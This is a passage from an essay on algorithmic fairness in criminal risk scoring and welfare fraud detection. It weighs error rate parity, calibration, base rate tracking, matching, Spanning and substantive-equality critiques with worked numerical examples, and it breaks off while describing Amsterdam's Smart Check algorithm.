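Long also objects that nobody knows, when making a decision, who will not reoffend. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip know that all 150 applicants are short enough to go, but must turn away 30. The fair solution is a lottery that gives each person a 20% chance of exclusion, which also gives men and women the same chance. Long thinks this explains why equal false positive rates are appealing. But a judge cannot hold a lottery among harmless defendants without knowing who they are. The judge can equalize their chances only by using different thresholds for people who appear equally risky.

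This objection seems too strong. Officials don't know which individuals a tool will wrongly flag, but they can estimate from past cases how often it will do so in each group. They can therefore be responsible for how a policy distributes these errors among groups.

Criminal trials raise the same issue. Jurors do not know which defendants are innocent, but most people would be troubled if innocent defendants of one race faced a higher risk of conviction. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) cites Di Bello and O'Neil, who argue that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction.

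*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) finds that this principle avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates but has unconvincing implications in other common cases, such as when the evidence is an effect of belonging to a group. A person's address would be an example if race affects where people can live. The paper proposes a revised principle that accounts for these causes, but defends it only for trials.

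Trials also differ from risk assessment in that a defendant is already guilty or innocent when the trial begins, whereas whether someone reoffends may depend on what happens after the decision. A person who really has a 70% chance of reoffending may avoid it partly by luck, and in that case the court has not overlooked a fact that would have cleared them. The case for equal error rates is therefore stronger when a tool detects something that already exists, such as guilt or a disease, than when it predicts what someone will do.

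### Whether a court weighs errors equally

Hellman's own argument is about how a court balances the two kinds of error. She starts by distinguishing belief from action. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but what the judge should do also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies because there was a bat in the house, even though infection is very unlikely, since untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

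The distinction is sound, but calibration still matters to fair treatment. A judge who doesn't know that a score overstates one group's risk will needlessly detain more of its members, so the mistaken belief leads to unequal treatment.

Hellman argues, more importantly, that a court should strike the same balance between errors for every group. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying that ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would plainly be unfair. Hellman therefore divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate, and calls it error ratio parity when the groups have the same ratio. In the two-group example, the ratio is 36/16 = 2.25 in group A and 8.6/53 = 0.16 in group B. The court appears to worry much less about wrongly detaining people in group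 A than in group B.

Hellman acknowledges that an unequal ratio suggests unfairness but does not prove it, because the ratio also depends on whom the court assesses. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court should release far more people for each one it convicts than if police arrested only strong suspects. The 2,000 extra low-level arrests in the earlier example would lower group A's ratio to 0.16, equal to group B's, although the court would still detain the same 600 people.

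#### Equal concern and the threshold

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) also focus on how decision makers regard errors. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about the plight of people in one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for those groups. People resent a lack of goodwill, and an official who cares less about one group will apply a different threshold to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat differences in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness.

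The reasoning behind a single threshold also implies that an official's threshold depends on how much they care about each kind of error. If wrongly detaining someone does harm c, releasing someone who reoffends does harm m and correct decisions do no harm, the court should detain people whose risk is above c/(c + m). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. An official who cares half as much about wrongly detaining people in group A will use a threshold of 0.33 for that group, which is clearly unfair.

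An auditor could not identify this official from error rates in the two-group example. Because the only scores are 0.7 and 0.2, thresholds of 0.33 and 0.5 flag the same people. An official who cares equally about both groups and one who does not would both have false positive rates of 36% in one group and 8.6% in the other. With a wider range of scores, their error rates could differ, but an auditor would still need to know how risk is distributed within each group to separate the effect of the threshold from that of the base rates. An auditor who can find out the thresholds should examine them directly.

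#### A reason to investigate

The remaining argument is that unequal errors are a reason to investigate further. Fleisher's *Fairness Criteria as Evidence* similarly treats fairness criteria in general as evidence of unfairness, rather than as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. Hellman thinks a difference in error ratios should prompt officials to check whether the data are biased against a group and whether the tool carries an earlier injustice forward.

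One might object that the difference adds little evidence, because unequal errors are expected when a tool is calibrated and the groups have different base rates. Hellman answers that the errors show how the difference in base rates affects people. The more serious the consequences, the more it is worth spending to check the data. This is a good reason for an audit, but it does not mean that every fair tool must have equal error rates.

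### Past injustice

Accurate data can still be the result of injustice. Suppose Black students attended worse schools and so left school earlier, and leaving early predicts reoffending. A court that relies on this information uses one injustice as a reason to impose another burden. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A parole board does something similar if it keeps people in prison because they suffered child abuse, even if abuse does predict reoffending.

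These are strong examples, but they trouble us because of how the court uses a particular fact, not how often it makes mistakes. If abuse were equally common in two groups, a parole board could use it without creating any difference in error rates, but would still compound an injustice.

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that worse predictions for a systematically disadvantaged group can be open to moral criticism even apart from their consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for an advantaged group. A society's history of injustice can make performance gaps matter, so gaps between the rooms in Hedden's coin example need not matter.

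On this view, the two-group tool could be unfair to group A, since its predictions are wrong for 26% of people in that group and 22% in group B. The remedy would be better information about group A, not more errors in group B. But a tool can perform equally well for two groups by one measure and unequally by another. COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about equally well among Black and white people, yet its false positive rates were unequal. Lazar and Stone's theory therefore can't show that a tool like COMPAS is unfair without a further argument about which kind of performance matters.

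*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two crime-forecasting algorithms that both distribute harm unevenly under structural injustice. The two still seem morally different, and the paper argues that neither compounding injustice nor predictive justice can fully explain why.

### What equal false positive rates would require

When a calibrated tool has a higher false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate, a court can equalize the rates only by raising that group's threshold or lowering the other group's. In the two-group example, there are only two possible scores, so the court would have to choose randomly among people with the same score. The table compares three ways to do this, with group A's figure first.

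| | Original flags | Flag fewer in A | Flag more in B | Keep the total at 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 36%, 8.6% | 8.6%, 8.6% | 36%, 36% | 27%, 27% |
| FNR | 16%, 53% | 80%, 53% | 16%, 37% | 38%, 43% |
| People flagged | 800 | 343 | 1,040 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 240 | 103 | 432 | 319 |
| Reoffenders missed | 240 | 560 | 192 | 319 |

A court could equalize false positive rates by flagging fewer people in group A. This would free 457 people with a score of 0.7, of whom 137 would not reoffend and 320 would. Flagging more people in group B would also equalize the rates, but it would detain 240 people with a score of 0.2, including 192 who would not reoffend, and benefit nobody in group A. The last option would free 157 people in group A with a score of 0.7 and detain 157 in group B with a score of 0.2, resulting in more false positives and more false negatives overall.

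Supporters of equal error rates do not have to accept harming group B. They can say that equality is one aim among several, and that making one group worse off for no one's benefit is wrong for other reasons. That is a fair reply, but it means a court cannot tell from error rates alone whether it has made things better.

Hellman would rather make the tool more accurate than set separate thresholds, which she thinks US constitutional law would treat as racial discrimination. She would let the tool use race to decide which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not Black defendants. Hellman argues that this use of race may be lawful, and that better accuracy would reduce both errors and the difference between groups.

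Hellman also rejects the idea that benefits to other people can make up for unfairness to the people a tool scores. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging a criminal justice tool by whether it does a racial minority more good than harm overall, counting the crimes it prevents. Hellman responds with the example of an exam that gives many well-prepared men low grades. Less skilled men who never took the exam may face less competition for jobs as a result, but this does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example supports her narrow point about fairness, though a court might still decide that preventing crime matters more.

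Long points out that equalizing false positive rates seems attractive for COMPAS partly because Black defendants are disadvantaged and also have the higher recorded base rate. But the group with the higher base rate is not always the disadvantaged one. Men reoffend more often than women, so equal false positive rates for the sexes would generally require courts to detain women at lower levels of risk than men.

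Corbett-Davies and Goel accepted that separate thresholds could make sense if detention did more harm in one group, and Long agrees, since this reason does not depend on base rates. If wrongly detaining someone in group A did three times as much harm as releasing someone who reoffends, the threshold for group A would be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the court should not detain anyone in that group with a score of 0.7. Long also accepts that needless detentions may do more damage in a community that already has many of them.

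### Detention compared with support services

How much each error matters also depends on what officials do with the score. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants would be less of a concern if a high-risk label brought "greater access to support and opportunities" instead of jail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar point to Grant. In the two-group example, changing how officials use the score could change which group has the more serious complaint, even if the tool's scores and error rates stayed the same.

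| | If a flag means detention | If a flag means an offer of support |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would not reoffend: 180 in A, 60 in B | Lose their liberty needlessly | Receive help they may not need |
| Not flagged, would reoffend: 80 in A, 160 in B | Go free | Miss help that might have kept them out of trouble |

If a flag means detention, the people wrongly flagged have the strongest complaint, and most of them are in group A. If a flag means an offer of support, the strongest complaint comes from people who would reoffend but are not flagged. The tool misses 53% of the people in group B who would reoffend, compared with 16% in group A.

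Equalizing false positive rates could do harm in a support program. Reducing group A's rate to 8.6% would withdraw help from 457 people, including 320 who would reoffend without it. Long makes the same point with a program that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money. If unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would always give some reason to equalize them, but Long thinks it gives none in this case.

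The best reply is that the original claim was about bearing a burden, not receiving a label. On that view, false positive rates matter when a flag leads to jail, and false negative rates matter when it leads to help. This avoids Long's example, but it means nobody can judge whether the error rates are fair without knowing how officials will use the tool. Even a support program can become a burden if it comes with compulsory meetings or monitoring.

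Hellman agrees with Mayson that making errors less harmful reduces the unfairness, but she expects practical and political resistance to replacing detention with support. Other fields would also need different solutions. A lender, for example, would need another way to reduce the harm to people it wrongly refuses.

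## The case for tracking base rates, and other compromise criteria

Calibration compares people who have the same score, and equal error rates compare people who have the same outcome. Base rate tracking compares whole groups. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, restates this criterion, which he first proposed in 2022. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

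**E(S | G = A) − E(S | G = B) = P(Y = 1 | G = A) − P(Y = 1 | G = B)**

The two-group example passes. The average scores are 0.5 and 0.3, and so are the recorded base rates, so both sides equal 0.2.

The equation requires the gap in scores to be no larger than the gap in base rates, so that a tool doesn't exaggerate how much riskier one group is, and no smaller, so that it doesn't understate a real difference. If women reoffend much less often than men, Eva thinks it would plainly be unfair to predict similar rates for both.

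Eva sees this as a group version of an older idea, that a tool should treat people differently only as far as they differ. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues applied the idea to individuals, requiring the difference between two people's scores to be no greater than the difference between the people. But it is hard to say how different two defendants are, because equally accurate models can rely on different traits and give different answers, and human judges may bring their own biases. Eva argues that groups avoid this problem, because two groups are exactly as similar in reoffending as their base rates are. This is an advantage, though someone still has to decide which groups to compare.

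### How it differs from calibration

If a score is calibrated within groups, it also tracks base rates, because each group's average score equals its base rate. Weak calibration, the form Chouldechova uses, doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in each group. If the tool in the two-group example sorted people as before but attached different numbers to the two categories, it would still be weakly calibrated, but each group's average score may no longer equal its base rate.

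| Scores | Average, group A | Average, group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Weak calibration holds in every row, because in both groups 70% of people with the higher score and 20% of people with the lower one reoffend. But scores of 0.9 and 0.1 exaggerate the difference between the groups, and scores of 0.5 and 0.4 nearly erase it.

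How much this matters depends on whether officials take the scores at face value. A judge who knew that 70% of people with a score of 0.9 reoffend could make the same decisions as before. A court that detained everyone who scored above 0.8 would detain 800 people whose actual risk is below 0.8, 600 of them in group A. Group A would bear most of the harm, although the tool overstates the risk of each of the 200 people in group B by just as much.

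Base rate tracking also places no limits on who gets which score within a group. If the tool gave group A's 600 high scores to people chosen at random, the group's average would still be 0.5. Eva acknowledges that the criterion would not detect a swap of scores between a well-qualified and a badly qualified applicant, and proposes it only as a necessary condition for fairness, to use alongside others. But strict calibration, the most obvious criterion to pair it with, already implies base rate tracking, so base rate tracking adds something only for people who think strict calibration demands too much and weak calibration too little.

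Eva also says that base rate tracking exposes redlining better than many rival criteria do. But it would not expose the bank in the earlier example, which estimated risk from ZIP codes alone, because the bank's average scores of 0.26 for Black applicants and 0.14 for white applicants exactly matched the groups' default rates. Redlining violates base rate tracking only if it also distorts the gap between the groups' average scores.

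### Base rate tracking and COMPAS

In *Reevaluating COMPAS* (2023), Crespo, Rando and colleagues used four measures of how far ethnic groups' average COMPAS scores depart from their reoffending rates. They found significant departures on all four and concluded that anyone who accepts base rate tracking has good reason to worry about racial bias in COMPAS.

COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so they must be converted before they can be compared with base rates, and the result depends heavily on the conversion. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the gap between Black and white defendants' average scores is about twice the gap in their rearrest rates. But the position of the threshold alone can produce such a mismatch, and even the two-group tool, whose scores track base rates exactly, would fail this test.

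One could instead replace each COMPAS band with the overall rearrest rate of the people in it. Flores and colleagues found that Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants in the same band, so the converted scores would slightly understate the recorded gap in rearrests between the two groups. COMPAS could therefore exaggerate or understate that gap, depending on what probability an official assigns to each score. The departures that Crespo and colleagues found are most worrying if judges treat the scores as probabilities, and are weaker evidence that COMPAS ranks Black defendants too high.

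### Objections to base rate tracking

Fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, which screens everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely to carry forbidden items. Screening everyone seems fair, while extra screening for high-risk passengers may not. The example challenges the demand that a tool reflect real differences, but not the demand that it avoid exaggerating them.

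Eva could reply that screening is a decision rather than an estimate. An airport can know that risks differ and still decide to screen everyone. He makes a similar distinction for groups whose high base rates result from discrimination. He suggests that one might think it fair for a tool to give these groups higher scores, but also think that officials should treat them more leniently than others with the same score. This distinction protects the criterion from the airport example but weakens the original intuition. If officials may fairly treat two groups alike despite different risks, a tool that understates the difference is inaccurate, but showing that it is also unfair requires a further argument.

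#### Conflicts with other criteria

The impossibility theorems also apply to base rate tracking, which conflicts with class balance just as calibration does. It also conflicts with the version of statistical parity that requires groups to have equal average scores. Reich and Vijaykumar's workaround for calibration also works for base rate tracking, so a score can track base rates while the flags based on it have equal error rates.

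Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios. The ratio version requires the average score divided by the base rate to be the same across groups. Adding 0.1 to everyone's score in the two-group example would satisfy the difference version but not the ratio version, because 0.6/0.5 is 1.2 and 0.4/0.3 is about 1.33.

Stewart and colleagues state that the ratio version conflicts with class balance in all the same cases, but they overlook an exception. Suppose a tool identifies 40% of the reoffenders in each group with certainty, scores them 1 and scores everyone else 0. Reoffenders then average 0.4 in both groups and non-reoffenders average 0, so class balance holds. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%, their average scores are 0.2 and 0.12. Both are 0.4 times the base rate, so the ratio version holds too. The exception has little practical use because it requires a tool that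 never gives a non-reoffender a score above 0.

#### What the criterion would require for every group

In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Stewart (2024) evaluates each fairness criterion by asking what a tool would look like if it satisfied the criterion for every possible way of dividing people into groups. He calls this the criterion's ideal.

The ideal for base rate tracking is perfect prediction. When each person forms a separate group, that group's base rate is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. Base rate tracking then requires every score to miss the outcome by the same amount in the same direction. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a score cannot be too high for someone who has the outcome or too low for someone who does not. If the population includes both kinds of people, every score must therefore be exactly right.

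| Criterion | What it requires if it holds for every grouping |
|---|---|
| Calibration | A score of 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else |
| Base rate tracking | A score of 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else |
| Ratio version of base rate tracking | The same score for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else |
| Class balance | The same score for everyone with the outcome, and the same score for everyone without it |
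| Weak calibration | No score that someone with the outcome shares with someone without it |

Stewart thinks a tool that predicts perfectly can't be unfair, but one that meets the other ideals can be. A tool could meet the class balance ideal by giving everyone the same score, or by giving reoffenders lower scores than everyone else. It could meet the weak calibration ideal by giving each person a different score, with every Black person's score above every white person's.

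This gives some reason to prefer the difference version of base rate tracking to the ratio version, but no reason to prefer either to calibration, which has the same ideal as the difference version. Stewart doubts that a criterion must have an attractive ideal to be necessary for fairness. If calibration were necessary, everything that follows from it would be necessary too, including trivial requirements such as making a forecast at all. He is more confident that an ideal can be one consideration among several.

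Stewart argues that a tool's treatment of arbitrary groups matters because lists of protected groups leave people out. For example, a tool that is fair by race and sex but biased against rural people seems less fair than one without that bias. This is a good reason to check more groups, but it does little to show which errors to tolerate when perfect prediction is impossible.

### Comparing matched members of each group

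The theorems depend on groups having different base rates, so one might avoid the conflict by comparing only people who are otherwise alike. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) proposes doing this with matching, a method for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Researchers pair members of two groups who have similar characteristics and leave out people without a counterpart. Beigang argues that equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict when applied to the matched groups.

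Suppose the two-group tool gives a score of 0.7 to people with several prior convictions and 0.2 to people with few. Group B has only 200 people with several convictions, and group A has only 400 with few. Matching on convictions therefore leaves 600 people in each group.

| | A, everyone | B, everyone | A, matched | B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Recorded base rate | 50% | 30% | 37% | 37% |
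| FPR | 36% | 8.6% | 16% | 16% |
| FNR | 16% | 53% | 36% | 36% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The matched groups satisfy every criterion because they contain the same mix of records, and people with the same record reoffend at the same rate in both. But the comparison omits 400 people in group A whom the tool flagged, including 120 who will not reoffend. It therefore shows that both criteria hold for the matched groups, but does not show that either holds for the full groups. Someone who objects that harmless people in group A more often have misleading records would not find the matched figures reassuring.

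Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried the method on the Broward County data. They drew 1,000 pairs of Black and white defendants matched on sex, age, charge and number of prior convictions. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22 percentage points to 8, the gap in false negative rates from 20 to about 6, and the gap in PPV from 5 to 3. Their measure of the conflict, the sum of the two error-rate gaps minus the PPV gap, fell from 0.37 to 0.11.

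The disparity therefore shrank but did not disappear. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate in all ten datasets that Honenberger and colleagues examined, matched or not, and they take this as stronger evidence that COMPAS is unfair by that standard. But as with ProPublica's regression, some of the remaining gap may come from facts that COMPAS uses and the comparison leaves out. The matched sample was also unusual, since only 20% of its members had more than one prior conviction, compared with 51% of the full dataset, and some records appeared up to seven times.

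A deeper objection is that race may not be separable from the characteristics researchers match on. If race affects where people live and how often police stop them, it also affects their criminal records. Matching on those records then removes part of the effect an auditor wants to detect. But if researchers match on too few characteristics, the base rates still differ and the fairness criteria still conflict.

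The ZIP-code bank shows how much an audit's result depends on this choice. If an auditor matches Black and white applicants who live in the same ZIP code, the bank appears to treat them identically. If the auditor matches applicants with the same true risk, the audit shows that the bank approves a far smaller share of creditworthy Black applicants than of creditworthy white ones. Eva raises the same difficulty about judging whether two individuals are similar, and asks how strongly a trait may correlate with race before it should no longer count. An auditor can't resolve this by matching, and so needs a separate argument about which differences may legitimately affect a score.

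### Spanning

In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) keep class balance, which they call equalized odds, and weaken calibration until the two are compatible. Their weaker criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. A calibrated score always satisfies Spanning, because each group's average score equals its base rate and an average lies between the lowest and highest values.

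A tool would violate Spanning if it gave everyone in a group with a 25% base rate a score above 0.25, because it would overstate the risk of the group as a whole. One objection is that overestimates can help people, for instance when a college predicts which applicants will succeed. Nielsen and Stewart reply that admitting students who then struggle could reinforce stereotypes about their group, and that applicants from other groups might have a complaint. They would also consider prohibiting only errors in the harmful direction.

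Spanning and class balance can both hold, as they do for a tool from an earlier example. In each group, the tool gives a score of 0.7 to 70% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders, and 0.2 to everyone else, so class balance holds. The base rates of 50% and 30% both lie between 0.2 and 0.7, so Spanning holds too. But base rate tracking fails badly, because the groups' average scores are 0.425 and 0.375, a gap of 5 points, while their base rates differ by 20 points.

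Much of calibration's appeal is lost here, because a score of 0.7 indicates a higher risk in group A than in group B, and a judge again has a reason to read it differently for each group. Spanning keeps only the rule that a tool must not score everyone in a group above the group's base rate, or everyone below it.

Spanning is also easy to satisfy. A tool could give one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1, and score everyone else however its designers liked. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they don't consider Spanning sufficient for fairness, and that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and class balance in this way without knowing who will have the outcome.

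That is true if class balance must hold exactly, but an auditor would accept tiny differences. If the tool gives 0.4 to everyone except those two people in each group, spanning holds, and the average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders each differ between the groups by less than 0.003. The tool nearly satisfies both criteria while predicting almost nothing. Spanning shows that part of calibration is compatible with class balance, but a useful standard must also require accuracy.

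### Dependence on the recorded base rates

An audit of base rate tracking is only as accurate as the base rates it uses. Suppose that 40% of group A in the two-group example actually reoffend, not the recorded 50%, and that the records for group B are correct. The true gap is then 10 percentage points. The tool's average scores of 0.5 and 0.3 differ by twice that much, but an auditor who relied on the records would find that the tool tracks base rates perfectly. The same auditor would fail a tool with average scores of 0.4 and 0.3, even though those scores match the true rates.

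## The case for judging the whole decision, not the score

The criteria discussed so far compare a score or flag with recorded outcomes. They do not cover why one group's risk is higher or what happens to the people a tool flags. Some critics think the impossibility theorems look so troubling only because of this narrow focus. Green and Hu wrote in 2018 that calling the result an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory," a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

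### Formal and substantive fairness

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) borrows the distinction between formal and substantive equality from legal and political theory. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality means removing the social hierarchies that make some groups do worse by that standard. A college that admits students purely on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but if Black applicants had worse schooling, its admissions will carry that disadvantage forward. Green argues that research on algorithmic fairness mostly pursues formal equality, whether it defends calibration or tries to balance several criteria.

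Green's main argument concerns a tool that predicts perfectly, and so satisfies both calibration and error-rate balance. In the two-group example, it would flag the 500 people in group A and the 300 in group B who will reoffend. A court that followed it would detain 50% of group A and 30% of group B without making a mistake. If group A's higher rate results from discrimination and poverty, Green thinks the court would be punishing the group for conditions that others unjustly imposed on it, while appearing fair. He accepts that Black Americans have a higher risk of committing crime even after allowing for biased policing, and attributes the difference to oppression, so his argument does not depend on faulty records.

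This is a good reason to doubt that any criterion based on errors is sufficient for justice. It is a weaker objection to Hedden, who claims only that calibration may be necessary.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. "Relational" reforms reduce the difference in risk before anyone reaches court. He cites research linking education, welfare and affordable housing to lower crime, and would also decriminalize behavior that governments made illegal in order to subjugate minorities. "Structural" reforms make a high-risk label less harmful. Courts could detain fewer people, respond to risk with support, or limit the damage that detention does to a defendant's job prospects and chances at trial. According to Green, several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending.

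Green would choose a reform first and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. For example, several states have used algorithms to clear criminal records faster, and statistical analyses of police stops have supported campaigns against stop-and-frisk. He would still use the ordinary fairness tests where group differences do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one.

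Only the relational reforms can remove the mathematical conflict that the theorems describe. If they lowered group A's base rate to 30%, a tool could in principle satisfy both calibration and class balance. Structural reforms leave the base rates and the conflict unchanged, but reduce how much depends on it.

In his 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*, Green argues that data scientists should judge algorithms by their effects in the world. In an interview about the book in Hendrix's *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), he recalled helping to build a model that predicted which properties in Memphis needed investment. The city lacked the money to act on the predictions, and the web platform soon stopped working because nobody had the resources to maintain it. No test of accuracy or fairness would have revealed either problem.

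### Whether risk justifies detention at all

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people because of their risk means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, and critics argue that this fails to respect them as responsible agents. Narayanan does not take a side but thinks that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from this debate. Equal error rates would show that a court treats two groups alike, but would not establish that it may detain anyone because of their risk.

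He also thinks researchers avoid the question of how dangerous someone must be before a court may detain them. In 2018 Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without increasing jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They left the choice between these benefits to judges and society.

Stevenson and Mayson tried to answer the question with a survey that asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does grave harm, so that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

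If they are right, the dispute over error rates loses much of its practical importance. If the harm of detention puts the threshold above 0.7, the court in the two-group example should detain nobody, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups. Green cites a 2018 study which found that detention reduces crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. For defendants like those in the study, detention would have no overall public safety benefit to justify its harm.

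However, the survey is a weak basis for an exact threshold. People may misjudge what jail is like, and Narayanan acknowledges that other methods could give different results. Respondents also weighed two harms that they would suffer themselves, whereas a court must weigh harm to a defendant against harm to someone else.

Narayanan's other main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would satisfy class balance and statistical parity, yet applicants would be rejected for no reason. Checking calibration would expose such a tool, because applicants with high scores would do no better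 at work than those with low scores. The example is therefore a strong objection to audits that compare only selection rates or error rates.

### Relational equality

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang argues that courts should be more lenient with Black defendants because detention harms Black communities more. Zhang relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that people are equal when they can deal with one another as equals in a democratic society. To do so, everyone needs certain basic capabilities, such as being safe and healthy, being able to work, and having equal standing as a citizen.

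Jail threatens all of these. Defendants risk assault and illness, may lose their jobs and often cannot vote in practice. In neighborhoods where many people are already in jail, further detentions also harm people who remain free. Children lose contact with their parents, and residents lose the social networks that help them find work. Zhang cites research that found more mental illness in such neighborhoods, even among people who had never been incarcerated.

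Equal error rates would not remove this difference in harm. If 20% of harmless defendants in each group went to jail, Black communities would still suffer more. Zhang therefore proposes an "affirmative" algorithm that lowers Black defendants' scores, which has the same effect as giving them a more lenient threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel had accepted that thresholds could differ if detention did more harm in one group, and Zhang gives reasons to think it does. Even if a court knew exactly who would reoffend, Zhang would have it release some Black defendants who were going to commit minor crimes.

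More lenient thresholds would allow some more crime, possibly in the neighborhoods Zhang wants to protect. Zhang replies that most of these crimes would be minor, noting that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., committed a violent crime. Detaining fewer people could also prevent some later crime. Zhang leaves the balance between fairness and public safety to local democratic decisions.

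It is also unclear how lenient the court should be. Zhang suggests lowering scores "slightly," but the effect of a small change depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. In the two-group example, raising group A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.69 would free nobody, while raising it to 0.71 would free 600 people, of whom 420 would reoffend.

Race is also only a rough guide to the neighborhoods with high incarceration rates that the argument about communities concerns. Zhang recognizes that the same reasoning could apply to other communities, depending on the city. Thresholds based on neighborhood would fit this part of the argument better. They might also avoid a legal problem. Green notes that an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants would often violate US law against disparate treatment.

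### Someone still has to set a threshold

A judge who must decide about a defendant tomorrow cannot wait for better schools and housing. As long as courts detain some people and release others, someone has to decide where to draw the line, and the conflict between the criteria returns.

Giving up risk scores would not avoid this conflict. Suppose a state detains everyone charged with a violent felony and releases everyone else. The charge then works like a score with two values, and Chouldechova's identity applies to it as it does to COMPAS. Support programs with limited places also need a way to choose among applicants. Green himself says his approach does not provide "an escape from all normative conflict."

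Narayanan's partial answer is that the number of places is rarely fixed. A government could spend less on predicting who needs help most and more on helping additional people. He cites work by Perdomo showing that this can do more good under certain conditions. If a program helps everyone who is eligible, or a court releases everyone, nobody needs a threshold.

Smaller reforms can matter a great deal even though they leave the conflict in place. Suppose the state in the two-group example ends detention for certain charges that account for half of the flagged people in each group, including half of those who will not reoffend. The number of people the court wrongly detains falls from 180 to 90 in group A and from 60 to 30 in group B. Harmless people in group A are still about four times as likely to be detained as those in group B, but 120 fewer harmless people are in jail in total. Equalizing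 the false positive rates while still detaining 800 people would have put more harmless people in jail.

### When judges override the recommendation

The effect of a score also depends on how officials respond to it. Albright studied judges who could override bail recommendations based on risk scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judges were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation for Black defendants than for white ones. A court may therefore treat people with the same score differently, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

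Some of this pattern could come from differences between courts. Narayanan describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within the same county, releases increased by similar amounts for both groups.

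There is still a case for giving judges some discretion. They sometimes override a score to account for something its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In another study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to identify welfare applications that might contain errors. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the problems. It also wanted to avoid another discrimination scandal after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud.

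Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical analysis. The city gave the reporters its code. Privacy law prevented it from sharing data on individuals, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own records.

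The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. A flag allowed investigators to demand bank statements and visit people's homes, but it did not mean rejection.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Its feedback led the city to remove age and other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

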